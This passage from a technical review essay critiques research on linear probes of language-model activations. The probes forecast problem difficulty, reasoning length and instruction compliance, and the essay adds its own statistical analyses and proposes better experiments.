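The probes predict human difficulty much better than they predict the model's own success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation between the probe's predictions and success rate falls from 0.58 to 0.40 as reasoning effort rises, while the correlation with human difficulty barely changes. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that human difficulty is easier to extract from the activations than the model's own difficulty, which becomes harder to extract as the model reasons more.

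Human difficulty is easier than the model's success rate to predict from the words alone, so the raw correlations are a bad guide to what the activations contribute. They don't show that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for the models themselves. TF-IDF reaches 0.72 to 0.74 on human difficulty without any activations, probably because the contests differ in topic and style as well as difficulty. In all five rows, the probe's lead over TF-IDF is larger for success rate (0.15 to 0.19) than for human difficulty (0.09 to 0.15). This doesn't prove that models represent their own difficulty better, since a predictor at 0.47 has more room to improve than one at 0.72.

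The success-rate labels are also noisier, especially for GPT-OSS-20B, whose labels come from five samples per problem. But noise can't explain the whole gap, because the Qwen probes reach only 0.64 even with labels from fifty samples.

Part of the remaining gap may come from comparing many students with a single model. A human rating averages over many students, so one student's odd strengths and weaknesses hardly affect it, whereas a model's success rate reflects all of its peculiarities, such as having seen a particular problem in training. Similarly, it would be harder to predict which problems one student will fail than which ones most students fail. A fairer comparison would use the average success rate of many models on the AMC problems.

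### Why the correlation falls with reasoning effort

GPT-OSS-20B solves more of the AMC problems when it reasons more. Its majority-vote accuracy rises from 60.3% at low effort to 77.8% at medium and 83.7% at high effort. The problems' success rates also become more similar. Many problems then have the same label, a success rate of 5 out of 5, so no predictor can rank them against each other.

Ties alone can lower the correlation a lot. Suppose a share $t$ of the problems have a perfect success rate and all other problems have different labels. For a large test set, a predictor that puts every pair of unequal labels in the right order, but gives no two problems the same score, has a Spearman correlation of

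$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1-t^3}$$

This is 0.94 if half of the problems are tied, 0.81 if 70% are and 0.70 if 80% are. These shares are illustrative, but the correlation can fall by a quarter, from 0.94 to 0.70, without any loss of information in the activations.

Test designers who use language models in place of students have the same problem. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) notes that difficulty estimates become unreliable when the simulated students' results vary too little, especially on easy questions that nearly all of them answer correctly.

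As with the AUROCs for majority votes, the text baselines decline along with the probe, which supports this explanation. From low to high effort, the correlation with success rate falls by 31% for the probe, 40% for TF-IDF and 37% for length. The human ratings and the text of each problem are the same at every effort level, so it would be surprising if the probe's correlation with the ratings had changed much.

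### Predicting failures from human ratings

On the AMC problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues' success probes predict which problems GPT-OSS-20B will fail by majority vote better than human difficulty ratings do, at all three effort levels. This is good evidence that the probes don't only detect human difficulty, because if they did, the human ratings should predict the failures at least as well. The comparison uses AUROC, which depends only on how the problems are ranked, so it is fair to the human ratings even though they aren't probabilities.

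The correlation between the probe's predictions and the human ratings also falls as effort increases, from about 0.65 to 0.45. The researchers interpret this to mean that human and model difficulty diverge as the model gets better at problems people find hard. Some divergence is likely, but the probe has fewer failures to learn from at higher effort, which makes its predictions noisier and would also lower the correlation.

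So the probe captures information about GPT-OSS-20B's failures that the human ratings don't. Part of that information could still come from the problem text, because the probe was trained on the model's own results and the human ratings were not based on them. TF-IDF, trained on the same results, does worse than the probe on AMC at every effort level, which rules out the simplest text-based explanation. A stronger test would train one predictor on the model's successes and failures, using a good text embedding and the human rating as inputs, and check whether adding the activations improves its forecasts.

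## How long the model will reason

Models usually reason for longer about harder problems, so a probe that detects difficulty can forecast reasoning length to some extent. Probes trained directly on length predict it quite well, and some researchers conclude that, before writing anything, a model plans how long it will reason. But the same model can write a few hundred tokens or a few thousand for the same question, so it matters which length the probe forecasts.

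### Average length, spread and needed length

Reasoning length is the number of reasoning tokens a model writes before its final answer. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and excludes the markers that open and close the reasoning. Other papers count the whole output, including the answer.

Because the software samples each token, the length $L$ of a response to question $q$ is random. It has an average and a variance:

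$$\mu(q) = \mathbb{E}[L \mid q], \qquad \sigma^2(q) = \text{Var}(L \mid q)$$

The needed length is the fewest tokens with which the model would still solve the problem reliably. Nobody can observe it directly, and it may be far below the average length.

Suppose a model writes five correct responses of 400, 600, 700, 900 and 2,400 tokens. The average is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 720. A forecast of 1,000 matches the average exactly but misses every response by at least 100 tokens. The 400-token response suggests that the problem can be solved in far fewer tokens than the average.

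Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, used two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, to sample ten responses to every question in GSM8K and MATH. They then ranked each question's responses from shortest to longest. Each ranking covers a single question, so all the variation within it comes from sampling.

This variation in length affects whether the answer is right. The DeepSeek model was most accurate with its second-shortest responses on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K. DeepScaleR was most accurate with its shortest responses on MATH and its second-shortest on GSM8K. The longest responses were never the most accurate, partly because the researchers cut responses off at about 8,000 tokens.

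The shortest of the ten responses was correct for over 60% of the questions, and for over 80% with DeepScaleR. Most of the longer responses to these questions were therefore longer than necessary. However, the model may have found a quick method by luck in its shortest response, so it might not always be able to solve the problem in so few tokens.

In a more direct test, Su and colleagues trained the models to prefer the shorter of two sampled responses, whether or not it was correct. Average response length fell by about 30% to 60%, while accuracy fluctuated without a large decline. Much of the reduction came from wrong responses, but correct ones also became 10% to 25% shorter.

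### How length relates to difficulty and success

Wrong responses tend to be longer than correct ones. These are Su and colleagues' averages in tokens, with the Pearson correlation between length and accuracy:

| Model | Problems | Correct responses | Incorrect responses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 | -0.53 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 | -0.68 |
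| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 667 | 842 | -0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 | -0.72 |

The limit of 8,000 tokens exaggerates the pattern on MATH, because a response that hits the limit is long and usually has no answer.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found a similar relation for GPT-OSS-20B on the AMC contest problems. The model's output is longer on problems that people find harder, and shorter on problems that the model solves more often. Both trends are stronger at higher reasoning effort. They conclude that length reflects how difficult people find a problem rather than how likely the model is to fail.

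The two trends can't establish that by themselves. GPT-OSS-20B fails more often on problems that people find hard, so reasoning length would correlate with both human difficulty and the model's failure rate even if it depended on only one of them. A better test compares problems that the model solves equally often.

Su and colleagues compared the lengths of two models' responses to MATH problems, with ten attempts per problem. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on the problems that both models always solved, and 2,833 on those that it always solved but the DeepSeek model did not. DeepScaleR's success rate was perfect in both groups, so the length of its responses must depend on something besides its chance of failing. The simplest explanation is that the second group needs more steps. Among the problems that a model never solved, response length followed no consistent pattern.

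### Forecasting length from the prompt

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained probes to forecast reasoning length directly. They tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B and four DeepSeek-R1 distillations of Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They randomly split problems from MATH into 90% for training and 10% for testing.

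The probe reads the activation at the marker that opens the reasoning, which is the last token before the model starts to write. It is a linear regression with a penalty known as the Lasso:

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w^\top h_i - b\right)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

Here $y_i$ is the number of reasoning tokens for problem $i$, and the researchers set $\alpha$ to 10. The penalty makes many weights exactly zero, so the probe uses only some of the activation's entries, unlike in ridge regression.

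The length of a model's reasoning is quite predictable before the reasoning begins. The correlation between predicted and actual length exceeded 0.8 for all five models and generally rose in later layers. In a further test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the correlation was between 0.84 and 0.85 in layers 25 to 30.

Sheng and colleagues didn't compare the probe with a text baseline, or with a predictor that used only the problem's difficulty level. Either might do well, since the models reason longer on problems at MATH's higher levels, and other probes can predict how hard a problem is for humans from activations at the end of the prompt.

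The model's chance of success could also account for some of the result. In the table above, length and accuracy on MATH have a correlation of -0.72 for the DeepSeek distillation with 1.5 billion parameters, which Sheng and colleagues also tested. A linear forecast of length from a perfect estimate of success alone would therefore have a correlation of about 0.72 with actual length in that experiment. A real probe estimates success imperfectly and would do worse, so success alone probably can't explain a correlation above 0.8, though success and difficulty together might.

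Calculating the correlation separately within each of MATH's five levels would test whether the probe detects only the level. If it does, the correlation would drop to about zero. A high correlation within levels would still be inconclusive, because problems at the same level differ in how many steps they need.

### The argument that models plan their length

From these results and several others, Sheng and colleagues argue that reasoning models plan their reasoning length in advance. They see a precedent in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which they cite for evidence that models may plan their confidence or their choice in a multiple-choice question before responding. Their own argument has five premises:

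1. A linear probe can forecast reasoning length before the model writes its first reasoning token.
2. As problems get harder, the activations shift along a single direction, and the size of the shift is roughly proportional to the extra reasoning.
3. The length probe predicts more tokens when given a vector that points along this direction.
4. Adding the vector to the activations makes the model reason for longer, and subtracting it makes the model reason less.
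5. The vector acts partly by changing how likely the model is to write the marker that ends the reasoning.

They conclude that the model sets its reasoning length through the size of the shift.

The predictability of reasoning length is weak evidence that the model has stored a target length. We can predict how long a walk will take from its distance, even if the walker has no time in mind. Similarly, a model may reason longer about a hard problem just because each step leads to another.

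The evidence for a single direction comes from averages. The researchers calculated the average activation $m_i$ for each difficulty level $i$ and subtracted the average for level 1:

$$r_i = m_i - m_1, \qquad i = 2, 3, 4, 5$$

They then measured how closely these four vectors align, using the cosine of the angle between each pair, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The cosines were around 0.99 in the best layer of each model. In one late layer of the Llama model, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.00.

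Some of this agreement is automatic, because all four vectors contain the same $-m_1$. Suppose the five averages had nothing to do with each other and were scattered at random around a common centre in a space with thousands of dimensions. Writing $\sigma_i^2$ for the expected squared distance of $m_i$ from that centre, the cosine would be about

$$\cos(r_i, r_j) \approx \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_i^2)(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2)}}$$

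If all the distances are equal, this value is 0.5. It can be higher if level 1 has fewer problems, because its average is then noisier. If level 1 had a third as many problems as each other level, and the levels didn't really differ, the value would be 0.75. To reach 0.99, the squared distance for level 1 would have to be 99 times as large as for the others. The shared average therefore can't explain the result.

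The vectors could match by coincidence if one entry of the activations varies far more than all the rest, because they would then have to point in either the same direction or opposite directions. Five unrelated averages would give four matching vectors 40% of the time, whenever level 1 had the highest or lowest average. But the vectors also get longer with every step from level 2 to level 5, and both would happen together by chance in only one case in 60. The same order appears in all the models, so the shift does follow the difficulty level. A cleaner test would compare vectors with no average in common, such as level 2 minus level 1 and level 4 minus level 3. For unrelated averages in many dimensions, the cosine between those vectors would be about 0.

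The direction is probably real, but because it was built from difficulty labels, it contains whatever changes from level 1 to level 5. That could include topic, prompt length, difficulty for humans and the model's chance of success, as well as any planned reasoning length.

The length probe's response to the vector adds little. For a linear probe, multiplying $r_i$ by the weights gives the average forecast at level $i$ minus the average forecast at level 1:

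$$w^\top r_i = w^\top m_i - w^\top m_1$$

Since the models reason longer about harder problems, any reasonably accurate length probe must give a positive number here. Similarly, if the four vectors are nearly parallel and the probe correctly predicts the average length at each level, the vectors' sizes must be roughly proportional to the extra tokens. Both results are consistent with planning, but they follow from the probe's accuracy and the vectors being nearly parallel. The paper's formula also adds the probe's constant $b$, which belongs in the forecast for a whole prompt but not in the effect of a vector.

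### Steering reasoning length

Steering is better evidence because it changes what the model does. On maths and other tasks, Sheng and colleagues added $\lambda$ times the average of the four vectors to the activations, with $\lambda$ between -0.2 and 0.2. The table gives average reasoning tokens and accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and on LiveCodeBench problems in which the model works out what a program does.

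| Model | Task | Tokens, λ = -0.2 | Tokens, λ = 0 | Tokens, λ = 0.2 | Accuracy, λ = -0.2 | Accuracy, λ = 0 | Accuracy, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPQA | 1,022 | 6,998 | 8,380 | 5.7% | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GPQA | 886 | 6,366 | 5,137 | 15.4% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | GPQA | 266 | 5,881 | 7,274 | 17.4% | 55.8% | 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B | GPQA | 6,490 | 8,088 | 9,863 | 48.4% | 60.6% | 55.9% |
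| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Code | 281 | 1,626 | 4,688 | 61.9% | 79.2% | 80.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code | 347 | 1,428 | 2,198 | 68.4% | 91.0% | 89.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Code | 231 | 1,202 | 3,466 | 52.1% | 79.5% | 86.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Code | 1,054 | 1,682 | 2,927 | 93.7% | 99.1% | 98.5% |

Subtracting the vector shortens the reasoning in every row, and adding it lengthens the reasoning in all but one, the 14-billion-parameter model on GPQA. Although the vector came from maths problems, its effect carries over to quite different tasks. On the maths problems, steering left the length of the final answer largely unchanged, which suggests that the vector doesn't simply make all of the model's output longer or shorter.

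The strongest negative steering also seems to damage some models. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, but three of the models score below 18%. Many of their responses presumably contain no usable answer. Shorter reasoning can't be the only problem, since a model could guess without reasoning.

The gains from longer reasoning are modest. Across three maths benchmarks, moderate positive steering raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 61.3% to 67.1%. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, that is 14 more correct responses out of 240, which could be partly luck. Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. On the code task, the smallest model's fell from 8.7% to 0.8% as its reasoning grew from 4,682 to 10,482 tokens. Sheng and colleagues found that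 this model's overlong responses strayed from the instruction and sometimes hit the token limit.

Steering shows that something along this direction influences when the model stops reasoning. It doesn't show that the prompt activations contain a plan, because the researchers added the vector at every layer and position, including those of the tokens the model was writing. The tool-calling experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues has the same weakness.

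Steering doesn't separate length from difficulty either. If the vector makes the model represent a problem as harder, the model may check its work more often at each step and so reason for longer without having a target length. When Lugoloobi and Russell steered a maths model towards "easy" with a direction trained on human difficulty, its responses got shorter.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by forcing a model to waste a few hundred tokens early in its reasoning. A model with a planned total should write less afterwards, while one that only responds to difficulty should write as much as it would have without the interruption.

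To find out how the vector changes the length of the reasoning, Sheng and colleagues looked at the logit of the token that ends it. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting all scores into probabilities. Subtracting the vector raised this token's logit and adding the vector lowered it, and the effect was much larger than for randomly selected tokens.

They also multiplied this logit by a constant. Doubling it in the 7-billion-parameter model cut the reasoning on MATH problems from 3,393 tokens to 1,013. But the final answer grew from 386 tokens to 5,795, as if the model had moved its reasoning there, and accuracy fell from 92.2% to 56.2%. Multiplying the logit by 0.8 lengthened the reasoning to an average of 11,309 tokens and reduced accuracy to zero.

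The researchers infer that planning changes the marker's logit, rather than the reverse. The experiment suggests that the vector affects more than the marker. However, multiplying a logit is crude because the effect depends on the logit's size and sign, so a gentler adjustment might work better. A general signal of difficulty could also affect many tokens, just as a plan could.

### The effect of the first reasoning token

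A model's first word of reasoning has a surprisingly large effect on length. Liu and colleagues studied three DeepSeek-R1 distillations, whose reasoning nearly always begins with "Okay", "Alright", "First" or "To". They forced the models to start with each of these words and let them continue freely. "Okay" and "Alright" led to long reasoning, while "First" and "To" led to short reasoning. The table combines each pair of openings, using 500 questions from each dataset:

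| Model | Problems | "Okay" or "Alright": tokens | Accuracy | "First" or "To": tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 1,659 | 88.5% | 168 | 82.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 1,189 | 95.0% | 170 | 92.0% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 1,554 | 88.5% | 158 | 71.3% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH | 3,553 | 78.0% | 404 | 66.5% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH | 3,010 | 88.3% | 383 | 75.8% |
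| Distill-Llama-8B | MATH | 3,303 | 81.7% | 387 | 58.6% |

For the same model and questions, the opening word changes the average response length by a factor of seven to ten. Each average is 50 tokens plus the average number that followed, excluding the few responses shorter than 50 tokens.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the opening matters only because it leads to different text. They took the first 200 tokens of an existing response, changed the first token, kept the other 199 and let the model continue. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote another 1,019 tokens after an unchanged long opening, 483 when the first token was changed to "To", and 347 when it was changed to "First". Accuracy fell by at most about one point. The effect was much weaker on the programming problems of HumanEval, where the same kind of change shortened the remaining reasoning by 5% to 13%.

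To see where the first token makes a difference, the researchers compared the model's next-token probabilities under a long and a short opening, with all the other text held fixed. At position $t$, they measured the gap between the two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$J_t = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p_t^{\text{short}} \,\Vert\, m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p_t^{\text{long}} \,\Vert\, m_t)$$

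Here $m_t$ is the average of the two distributions and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far a distribution is from it. The divergence is 0 if the opening makes no difference at that position. A tenth of the positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total divergence. Blocking attention from the most sensitive positions to the first token shrank the gap in length between "First" and "Okay" by 51% to 96%. So the model keeps attending to its opening word, which continues to affect how long it reasons.

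These results limit how accurately any forecast based only on the prompt can predict reasoning length. The prompt's activations are identical whether the model goes on to write "Okay" or "First", so the same activations can lead to 3,010 tokens or to 383. At most, the activations can determine how likely each opening is.

Forecasts of a single response's length are more accurate when the model nearly always opens the same way. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model starts a MATH problem with a long opening half the time, and each opening always leads to a response of the average length for that opening. The best forecast is the average of the two lengths, about 1,700 tokens, which is off by about 1,300 tokens for every response. If the chance of a long opening is 95%, the standard deviation of the response length falls from about 1,300 to about 570 tokens.

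This also affects how to interpret the probe's correlation of more than 0.8. Let $B$ be the variance of average length between questions, and $W$ the typical variance between responses to the same question. If the label is the average of $K$ responses, the highest possible correlation for a prompt-only probe is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{B}{B + W/K}}$$

A probe can predict the average length of a model's responses to a question very well and still predict the length of a single response poorly. Sheng and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question. If a probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the length of a single response, differences between questions would have to account for at least 71% of the variance in length. If the correlation were with the average length of the eight responses, that share could be as low as 23%, and the best possible correlation with a single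 response's length would then be 0.48.

The length probe may be detecting the model's likely opening word, since it reads the same position from which the model computes its first reasoning token. An example in Sheng and colleagues' paper fits this idea. The unsteered model begins with "Okay" and takes 2,253 tokens to add up an alternating series, while the steered model begins with "First" and gets the same answer in a short paragraph.

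The paper also lists how steering changes the scores of four words. Subtracting the vector lowers the score of "Alright" by 0.20 but hardly changes the score of "Wait". The paper calls these numbers logits, but some are so small that they look more like changes in probability. If so, subtracting the vector made the model 20 percentage points less likely to write "Alright", probably as its first word.

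Someone could test this by forcing every response to start with the same word and checking whether the probe still predicts length. If its correlation fell sharply, the probe would mostly be predicting the first word. If the correlation stayed high, the prompt activations would contain information about length beyond the choice of first word. Neither paper reports this experiment.

### OUTLETS and Fuel Gauge

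Two predictors from 2026 were designed for running models efficiently, where length forecasts help with scheduling and memory. They differ in when they make their forecasts:

| Predictor | What it reads | What it forecasts | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues' probe | Prompt only | Reasoning tokens | None |
| OUTLETS before the response | Prompt only | All output tokens | Small network on activations, two text models, asking the model |
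| OUTLETS during the response | Prompt and response so far | Remaining output tokens | Small network on activations |
| Fuel Gauge | Activations during the reasoning | Reasoning tokens | Average, median, direct forecast |

*OUTLETS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by having a small draft module propose several tokens that the full model then checks. The method combines activations from an early, a middle and a late layer of the full model and passes them through the draft module. A small network then predicts the logarithm of the length. This is more elaborate than an ordinary probe because the draft module is a trained transformer layer.

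Wen and colleagues tested OUTLETS on chat and instruction prompts, leaving out any response longer than 2,048 tokens. Unlike Sheng and colleagues, they compared it with text baselines. BERT and OPT, an open language model from 2022, predict length from the wording of the prompt. The "small network" column is closest to a standard prompt-only probe, since it predicts length from the full model's own activations. These are the average errors in tokens before the response begins:

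| Model | Prompts | Average length | OUTLETS | Small network | BERT | OPT | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ShareGPT | 356 | 80.6 | 84.9 | 132.8 | 135.2 | 283.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 250 | 46.0 | 46.8 | 102.9 | 112.8 | 285.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LMSYS | 258 | 70.6 | 92.4 | 126.7 | 144.3 | 178.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | ShareGPT | 1,054 | 186.7 | 210.8 | 262.2 | 255.2 | 936.2 |
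| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alpaca | 726 | 172.1 | 189.0 | 200.0 | 201.8 | 656.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | LMSYS | 792 | 166.8 | 189.1 | 224.4 | 229.4 | 800.0 |

The activations clearly help predict reasoning length. For Llama-3.1-8B, the small network's error is 27% to 55% lower than that of the better text baseline. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the only reasoning model of the three tested, it is 6% to 17% lower.

Assuming lengths follow a bell curve, always guessing the average would miss the length of ShareGPT responses from Qwen3, the reasoning model, by about 430 tokens. OPT, which uses only the text, reduces that error to 255, and OUTLETS reduces it to 187, so the text alone provides roughly 70% of the improvement. This makes the lack of a text baseline in Sheng and colleagues' experiment more concerning, though chat prompts vary in ways that maths problems don't.

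OUTLETS can also update its length forecast as the model writes. For Qwen3, its error averaged over the whole response is 117 tokens on ShareGPT and 94 on Alpaca, compared with 187 and 172 when it predicts from the prompt alone. These errors are comparable because the number of tokens already written is known, so an error in the remaining length is the same size as an error in the total. Using the partial response removes over a third of the original error, as one would expect if sampled tokens affect length.

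Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Fuel Gauge*, forecast length only from activations during the reasoning. Their method is based on an imagined fuel tank that is full when reasoning starts and empty when it ends. At token $i$ of a chain with $N$ tokens, a small network reads the activations of the last eight tokens at one layer and estimates the remaining fuel, $r_i = 1 - i/N$. The method then fits a straight line through all the estimates so far:

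$$r_i \approx 1 + k i, \qquad \hat N = -\frac{1}{k}$$

If the fuel has dropped to 0.8 after 500 tokens, the slope $k$ is -0.0004 and the forecast is 2,500 tokens. The researchers trained the network on only 200 responses to general-knowledge questions. They then tested it on other benchmarks, dividing the total error over all tokens by the total of the true values:

| Method | Qwen3-4B, GPQA | Qwen3-8B, GPQA | Qwen3VL-2B, MathVision | Qwen3VL-4B, MathVision |
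|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel Gauge | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Direct forecast from the same activations | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Average length | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Median length | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Fuel Gauge has the lowest error in every column, but the average and median are weak baselines. On a set of short video questions, their errors are between 3 and 8. The average of the test responses could never give an error above 2, so these baselines apparently come from the training questions. The paper has no baseline that uses the prompt's text.

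Fuel Gauge doesn't test whether the prompt alone makes reasoning length predictable, although Yang and colleagues take their results as support for that hypothesis. The fuel level is defined as 1 at the start of every response, so it gives no information about length until the model has begun to reason. The errors in the table are also averaged over the whole chain of thought, including the last tokens, when the fuel level is near 0 and the end is easy to predict. A fair test would report the error of a forecast made before the first reasoning token, alongside the error of a text baseline trained on the same questions.

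## Whether the model will follow an instruction

Some instructions are easy to check, such as a request for a summary in exactly three bullet points. Researchers have trained probes to predict, from the prompt's activations alone, whether a model will follow such instructions. The probes rank prompts well when their training data included the same types of instruction, but they do little better than guessing on new types. The good results may come mostly from recognising which instruction the prompt contains, which a program could do from the text.

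### What compliance means

A response complies if it satisfies the instruction in the prompt, whatever its quality otherwise. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, separate reading an instruction from carrying it out. In one of their tasks, Llama models had to give either the first or the last letter of a word such as "moonlight". The researchers replaced the activations over "first" with those over "last" from another run and checked whether the answer changed from "m" to "t". The swap often changed the answer in early layers but rarely did after a certain layer. By then the model had apparently read the instruction and no longer used the activations over that word. The experiment shows where the model reads the instruction, but it doesn't predict compliance, because a model can read an instruction to avoid commas and still write one in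 its fifth sentence.

Refusing a request can count as following an instruction. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, told a model to refuse malicious requests and comply with all others, so a refusal counted as compliance only if the request was malicious. A refusal can also comply by accident. For example, "I can't help with that" contains no commas, so a program would count it as following an instruction to avoid them.

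### Instructions that a program can check

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, uses only instructions that a program can check. It has 25 types of instruction, including these:

| Instruction | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Do not use any commas | No comma appears |
| Include the keywords "skills", "technology" and "career" | Each word appears |
| Use the word "qualifications" at least twice | The word's count is two or more |
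| End with a given sentence | The response ends in exactly those words |
| Include at least five placeholders, such as [name] | There are five or more pairs of square brackets |

Another language model could grade the responses instead, but it may be too generous. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) compared grading by programs with grading by GPT-4o on prompts with five instructions each. The programs counted 57.4% of responses as following all five, while GPT-4o counted 81.5%. With more instructions per prompt, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%.

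Language models can struggle to follow even instructions that are easy to check. *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml et al., 2025) reports that four small models followed IFEval's instruction to avoid commas only 11% to 24% of the time.

### Separating the instruction from the task

In IFEval, each type of instruction has its own set of about 20 tasks, such as writing a letter or a poem. A probe trained on these prompts might detect the task rather than whether the model will comply. Heo and colleagues therefore built a simpler dataset, IFEval-simple, in which five types of instruction share the same 100 tasks.

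One task is to write a résumé for a software engineer. The model gets this task five times, each time with a different instruction: include certain keywords, avoid certain words, repeat a word, add placeholders or end with a set phrase. The details of each instruction depend on the task. For example, the résumé must include "skills", "technology" and "career", while a joke about programmers must include "humor", "code" and "life".

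The researchers tested chat versions of Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, all with greedy decoding. They trained linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt, the middle of the response and the end of the response. They call the end of the prompt the "first token", but it comes before any output, so a probe there uses only the prompt.

They also compared three layers, which they call early, middle and last. The early layer is layer 14 of 32 in three of the models and layer 16 of 40 in the larger Llama, so it is closer to the middle of the network than the name suggests. It did slightly better than the other two on average. The researchers trained each probe on 70% of the tasks and tested it on the rest, with all five types of instruction in both sets. These are the AUROCs at the early layer:

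| Model | End of prompt | Middle of response | End of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Heo and colleagues conclude that the models may already "know" before they start writing whether they will follow an instruction. The probe's results at the end of the response are a reason to doubt this. The complete text determines whether the response complies, so a probe that detected compliance should do much better at that point than at the end of the prompt, but theirs does slightly worse for every model.

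### Recognising the instruction

The models find some of the five instructions much easier than others. These are the shares of responses that complied:

| Instruction | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a word | 86% | 92% | 91% | 100% |
| Include keywords | 79% | 87% | 86% | 94% |
| Add placeholders | 76% | 80% | 51% | 87% |
| Avoid certain words | 19% | 28% | 36% | 32% |
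| End with a set phrase | 24% | 17% | 27% | 14% |

A forecaster could ignore the activations, look up the type of instruction in this table and use its success rate as the score. The counts behind the percentages are enough to calculate how well this would work:

| Model | Probe at end of prompt | Instruction type alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.79 |
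| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The lookup beats the probe for all four models. The calculation assumes that the researchers pooled the five types when they computed each AUROC. The paper doesn't state this, but the way they split the data implies it. The lookup also has a small advantage because its success rates come from all the tasks, including the test tasks. Still, five success rates per model would be enough to match the probe, so the probe's AUROC is not evidence that the activations contain any information about compliance beyond the type of instruction.

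The paper's plots have the same problem. Heo and colleagues projected the activations onto two dimensions, and successes and failures separate fairly well for the three keyword instructions. But the models mostly fail to avoid words and mostly succeed at including or repeating them, so the plot would look the same if the activations only separated prompts that contain "do not include" from prompts that don't. The separation is weaker when all five instructions are plotted.

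Calculating the probe's AUROC separately for each instruction type, still on unseen tasks, would show whether it detects more than the type. A probe that recognises only the instruction type would score about 0.5 on each. A probe that scored well above 0.5 would be distinguishing the résumé whose keywords the model will include from the joke whose keywords it will miss. The paper doesn't report these separate scores.

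### Unseen types of instruction

Heo and colleagues measured AUROC within single instruction types only for probes trained on the other four types. The probes used activations from the end of the prompt. Their average AUROC over the held-out types was 0.52 for Llama-2-7B, 0.56 for Llama-2-13B, 0.50 for Mistral-7B and 0.55 for Phi-3-mini.

Four types may be too few to learn from, so the researchers repeated the test with 23 types in eight categories and 20 tasks per type. The averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.57 and individual categories from 0.12 to 0.94, but the extremes come from tiny samples. The 0.94 is for Mistral on punctuation, where the model succeeded on about 6% of prompts, or roughly one of 20.

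A probe trained on some instructions should work on new types if models have a general internal signal that they are about to comply, but fail if they have only separate signals for each instruction, such as one for whether the keywords fit the topic. Heo and colleagues infer from the results that models probably have no "global" direction for following instructions.

The results fit separate signals better than a strong general one, but they don't rule out a general signal. In the training data, the type of instruction predicts most of the difference between success and failure, so the probe can do well by recognizing the type and gains little from subtler features. On a new type, every prompt has the same instruction, so recognizing the type doesn't help to rank the prompts. The probe could then fail even if the activations contained a general signal, because it could do well in training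 without learning that signal.

A better test would subtract each instruction type's average activation and train the probe on equal numbers of successes and failures from each type. The probe could then no longer do well just by detecting the type. If it still failed on a new type, that would be much stronger evidence against a general signal.

A weak general signal is also hard to rule out. Each type has about 100 prompts, and some types have fewer than ten failures, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.06 to 0.12. Averages over four or five types have standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.05, so most of them would be compatible with a true value of 0.55 but not 0.65.

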